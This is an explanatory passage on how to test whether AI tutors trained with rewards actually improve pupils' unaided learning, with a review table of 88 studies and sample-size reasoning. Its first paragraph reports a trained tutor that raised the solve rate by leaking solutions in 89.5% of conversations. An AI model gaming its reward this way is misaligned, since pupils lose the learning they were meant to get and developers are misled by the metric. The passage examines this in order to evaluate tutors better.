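Even educators' ratings are only a prediction of whether pupils will learn. The final test is whether pupils who used the trained tutor can do more on their own than pupils who used the original. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues included the solve rate in their reward, but the trained tutor that raised it most leaked the solution in 89.5% of its conversations, so a higher solve rate doesn't show that pupils can do more on their own. The test should therefore use new problems, with neither the tutor nor the earlier conversation available. It should also involve real pupils, because simulated students make different errors and learn differently.

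Studies of AI tutors rarely go this far. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models:

| What the study did | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the quality of the teaching | 77 |
| Measured what people learned | 10 |
| Tested transfer to new material or memory after a delay | 1 |

Many of the other studies never claimed that anyone learned more, so these figures aren't a failure rate. But they do mean that researchers know much more about how AI tutors' teaching looks than about its effect on students.

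Adak and colleagues describe a tutor that students found more engaging than reading but that gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. They also describe a more encouraging case, in which a high school used an AI tutor for five months. The tutor used reinforcement learning to choose each student's next practice problem, and these students did better on a final exam taken without help than students who worked through a fixed sequence. The training affected the order of the problems, not the tutor's replies, so the result doesn't show that rewarding better replies would have the same effect.

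Such tests are rare partly because they need many pupils. A developer needs about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but worthwhile. A pre-test that predicts the final scores well can halve that number, but randomising whole classes instead of pupils raises it again. Few developers could run a trial like this for every version of a tutor. A more realistic plan is to use the judge every day, ask educators at each checkpoint, and test unaided learning before a major release.

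The learning test also checks the educators' judgment. If educators prefer the trained tutor but its pupils learn no more than other tutors' pupils, the rubric needs to change, even if the judge matched the educators perfectly.
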